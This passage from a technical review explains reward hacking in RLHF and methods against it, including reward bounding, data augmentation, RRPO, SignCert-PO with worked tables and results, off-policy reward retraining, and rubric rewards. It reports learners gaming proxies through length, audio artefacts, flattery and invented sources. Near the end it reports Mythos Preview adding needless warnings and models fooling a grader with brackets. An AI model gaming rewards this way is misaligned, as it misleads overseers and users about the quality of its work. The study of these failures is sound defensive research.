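ODIN is meant to remove a preference for long replies, but its learner wrote the longest ones. Clipping bounds the score but still failed, perhaps because the bounds rise with the running mean as the learner improves. A win rate near zero means the learner had collapsed, so the table mainly shows which methods were still working at the end of the run. Some of the other methods may have produced a good learner earlier.

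The benefit also depends on the algorithm. Very large rewards destabilise the predictions of PPO's value model. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no value model. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that steadier value estimates are an important source of the gain. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stabilising PPO's value estimates rather than from resisting the reward model's errors.

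### Training on harder examples

Other methods try to stop the reward model from learning the wrong preferences, whereas bounding leaves its preferences unchanged. Fu and colleagues list two approaches, information bottlenecks (used in InfoRM) and causal data augmentation.

An information bottleneck limits how much the reward model's internal representation can retain about a reply, so the representation keeps mainly what predicts people's choices. This should remove incidental details, but length may remain because it takes little information to represent and often predicts which reply people choose.

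Data augmentation adds comparisons so that a misleading feature no longer predicts the winner. If the longer reply wins in 85 of 100 pairs, adding 70 valid pairs in which the shorter one wins makes the split even, and a reward model that relies on length alone does no better than chance. The developer must either know which feature is misleading or be able to build pairs that break many such patterns at once.

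Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, tested robust training on emotional speech and had people judge the results. Their starting point was a system that passes the reward model's gradient directly to the speech generator. The generator had learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the reward model scored as emotion. The researchers fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 labelled recordings in three ways:

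- Softer labels reduced overconfidence. With five emotions, a "happy" recording counted as 92% happy and 2% each of the others.
- Mixed recordings, with part of one clip laid over another and the labels blended to match, made the score change more gradually between examples.
- Adversarial training shifted each recording's embedding in the direction that most increased the error, and trained the reward model to classify it correctly anyway.

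Twenty Mandarin speakers rated the speech from 1 to 5. With the original reward model, emotional expression scored 3.65 and naturalness 3.61, below the 3.72 for naturalness with ordinary fine-tuning. With the new reward model, the scores rose to 3.78 and 3.81, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The comparison also didn't include a reward model fine-tuned on the same recordings without the three techniques, so the extra human labels may account for some of the gain.

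### When a small change reverses an update

The sign of a reply's advantage determines whether an update makes the reply more or less likely, so an error in the sign trains the learner in the wrong direction. An error in the size only makes the step too long or too short.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sign. Considering every weight would require a separate gradient for each reply, which used too much memory, so they consider only the final weights w that turn an embedding into a score. The smallest change that flips a reply's sign is then

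```
radius = |advantage| / (distance of the reply's embedding from the group's average embedding)
```

Suppose the final weights are (1, 0.2) and a group contains four replies:

| Reply | Embedding minus the group average | Advantage | Radius | Advantage after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.4 |
| C | (−1.5, −2) | −1.9 | 0.76 | −1.15 |
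| D | (−0.5, −2) | −0.9 | 0.44 | −0.28 |

B is unusual in a feature that the reward model gives little weight. Lowering that weight from 0.2 to −0.05 would change B's advantage from 0.8 to −0.2, so the learner would avoid B instead of repeating it. A's advantage would stay at 2.0.

The algorithm, called SignCert-PO, assumes that the final weights could be wrong by up to ε in any direction and replaces each advantage with its least favourable value:

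```
corrected advantage = advantage × ( 1 − ε / radius )
```

The last column uses ε = 0.3. Replies with robust signs keep most of their influence, while B's update reverses because its radius is below ε. In practice, the developer chooses what fraction of each batch falls below ε and so has its updates reversed. The researchers tried fractions from 10% to 50%.

For replies of average quality, this correction means that a negligible difference in score can decide between two strong and opposite updates. A reply at a distance of 2 from the group average, with an advantage of 0.01, has a corrected advantage of 0.01 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.59. If its advantage were −0.01, the corrected value would be −0.01 + 0.3 × 2 = +0.59.

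The formula also implies that the method can miss exploits that the reward model's final weights, w, strongly favour. Since the advantage is the dot product of w and the difference between the reply's embedding and the group's average, the radius equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between the two. It is largest when a reply differs from the group in the direction that the reward model favours. If w strongly rewards length, the advantage of a reply that is merely longer has a robust sign, and the method will reinforce that reply.

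### Results of the sign correction

Ono and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. The table gives the share of replies that a gold model rated above the reference answer. Dr. GRPO is the uncorrected algorithm.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
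| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Behaviour-supported | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

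SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, although its lead with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was small. Behaviour-supported regularisation did much better than SignCert-PO on summaries with the smaller Qwen model. The ensemble helped with instructions but did worse than no correction on every summarisation task. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but full-sized members did no better on Pythia 1B (5.9%).

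The 39-point gain on Pythia 1B would be smaller for a developer who stopped training at the right time. Dr. GRPO averaged 55.8% at its best point before declining, and SignCert-PO averaged 62.1% at its best, a difference of about 6 points. However, a developer without a gold model would not know when to stop. A simpler version of SignCert-PO that used only the size of the advantage, without the embeddings, reached 54.3%, so most of the gain came from giving less weight to responses with scores close to the group's average.

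During training, the proxy's accuracy on pairs of the learner's own replies fell towards 50% under Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO added almost no computing time and, unlike AdvPO, did not need the reward model's training data. It still needed the KL penalty, since both it and Dr. GRPO collapsed when the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001. Its benefit shrank when the reward model was trained on more comparisons.

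The researchers used the gold model's win rate to choose the settings for every method, and no people judged the replies. A separate judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave lower win rates on Pythia 1B but ranked the methods in the same order, with 43.7% for SignCert-PO and 13.3% for Dr. GRPO.

### Collecting new labels

All these methods work with the comparisons the developer already has. A more direct repair is to have people compare the learner's current outputs and retrain the reward model on the results, so that its labels cover what the learner now produces. Before training, the exploit in the three-output example makes up 1% of outputs, so about 10 of 500 random pairs would compare it with a different output. Once it makes up 11%, about 98 would. The drawback is that the learner has to start exploiting an error before the new labels reveal it clearly.

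Fresh labels work well against exploits that people recognise, such as the garbled summaries from 2020, although the gains shrink from round to round. They do not remove the labellers' errors. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a flattering reply to an accurate one. The Bradley–Terry rule then scores the flattering reply ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. Another thousand comparisons from the same people will make the estimate of that gap more precise, and each new round of training will push the learner towards flattery again. Correcting the error requires different judges, more time to check the replies, or better information to check them against.

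### Reusing the old labels

Off-policy corrected reward modelling, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama proposed in 2025, retrains the reward model as the learner changes, without collecting more human judgements. It gives more weight to labelled replies that the current learner is more likely to write than the original model was, a technique called *importance weighting*. In the simplest version, if the learner writes one reply in a pair three times as often as the original model did, and the other twice as often, the pair's loss is multiplied by six.

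Importance weighting focuses the reward model's limited capacity on the kinds of reply the current policy tends to produce. But it only reweights existing judgements, so it can't help with an exploit that appears in none of the labelled pairs. The weights can also become extreme for long replies. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely than before, the whole reply is about 17,000 times as likely, and a handful of pairs can dominate training.

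Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries with Pythia 1B, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples. It raised Dr. GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, close to the 60.0% for SignCert-PO alone. Combining the two gave 62.3%. The runs with retraining used a single seed, so the last three figures are too close to rank the methods.

### Replacing one score with a checklist

A written rubric splits the judgement into separate questions, such as whether a reply answers the request, gives correct figures and cites a source. A language model usually checks each item, and the reward is the number or weighted share of items passed. Padding a reply doesn't raise the reward unless an item rewards it, and developers can see which items a suspicious reply passed. The total is also bounded, like the sigmoid reward.

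Rubrics can also cover how the learner reached its answer. Fu and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that rewarding correct final answers can reinforce invalid reasoning, and they describe rubrics that assess the intermediate steps instead. The R-Align results on sound reasons also support checking the reasoning.

But each criterion is still an imperfect proxy. Suppose a reply meets four of five criteria and lacks only a source. If the checker can't look sources up, inventing one raises the reward from 0.8 to 1.0, while admitting that no source is available leaves it at 0.8. Mythos Preview exploited a single criterion in much the same way by adding unnecessary warnings. The checker itself can also be exploited. Models in training fooled the model grader with extra brackets, even though the grader had the correct answers.
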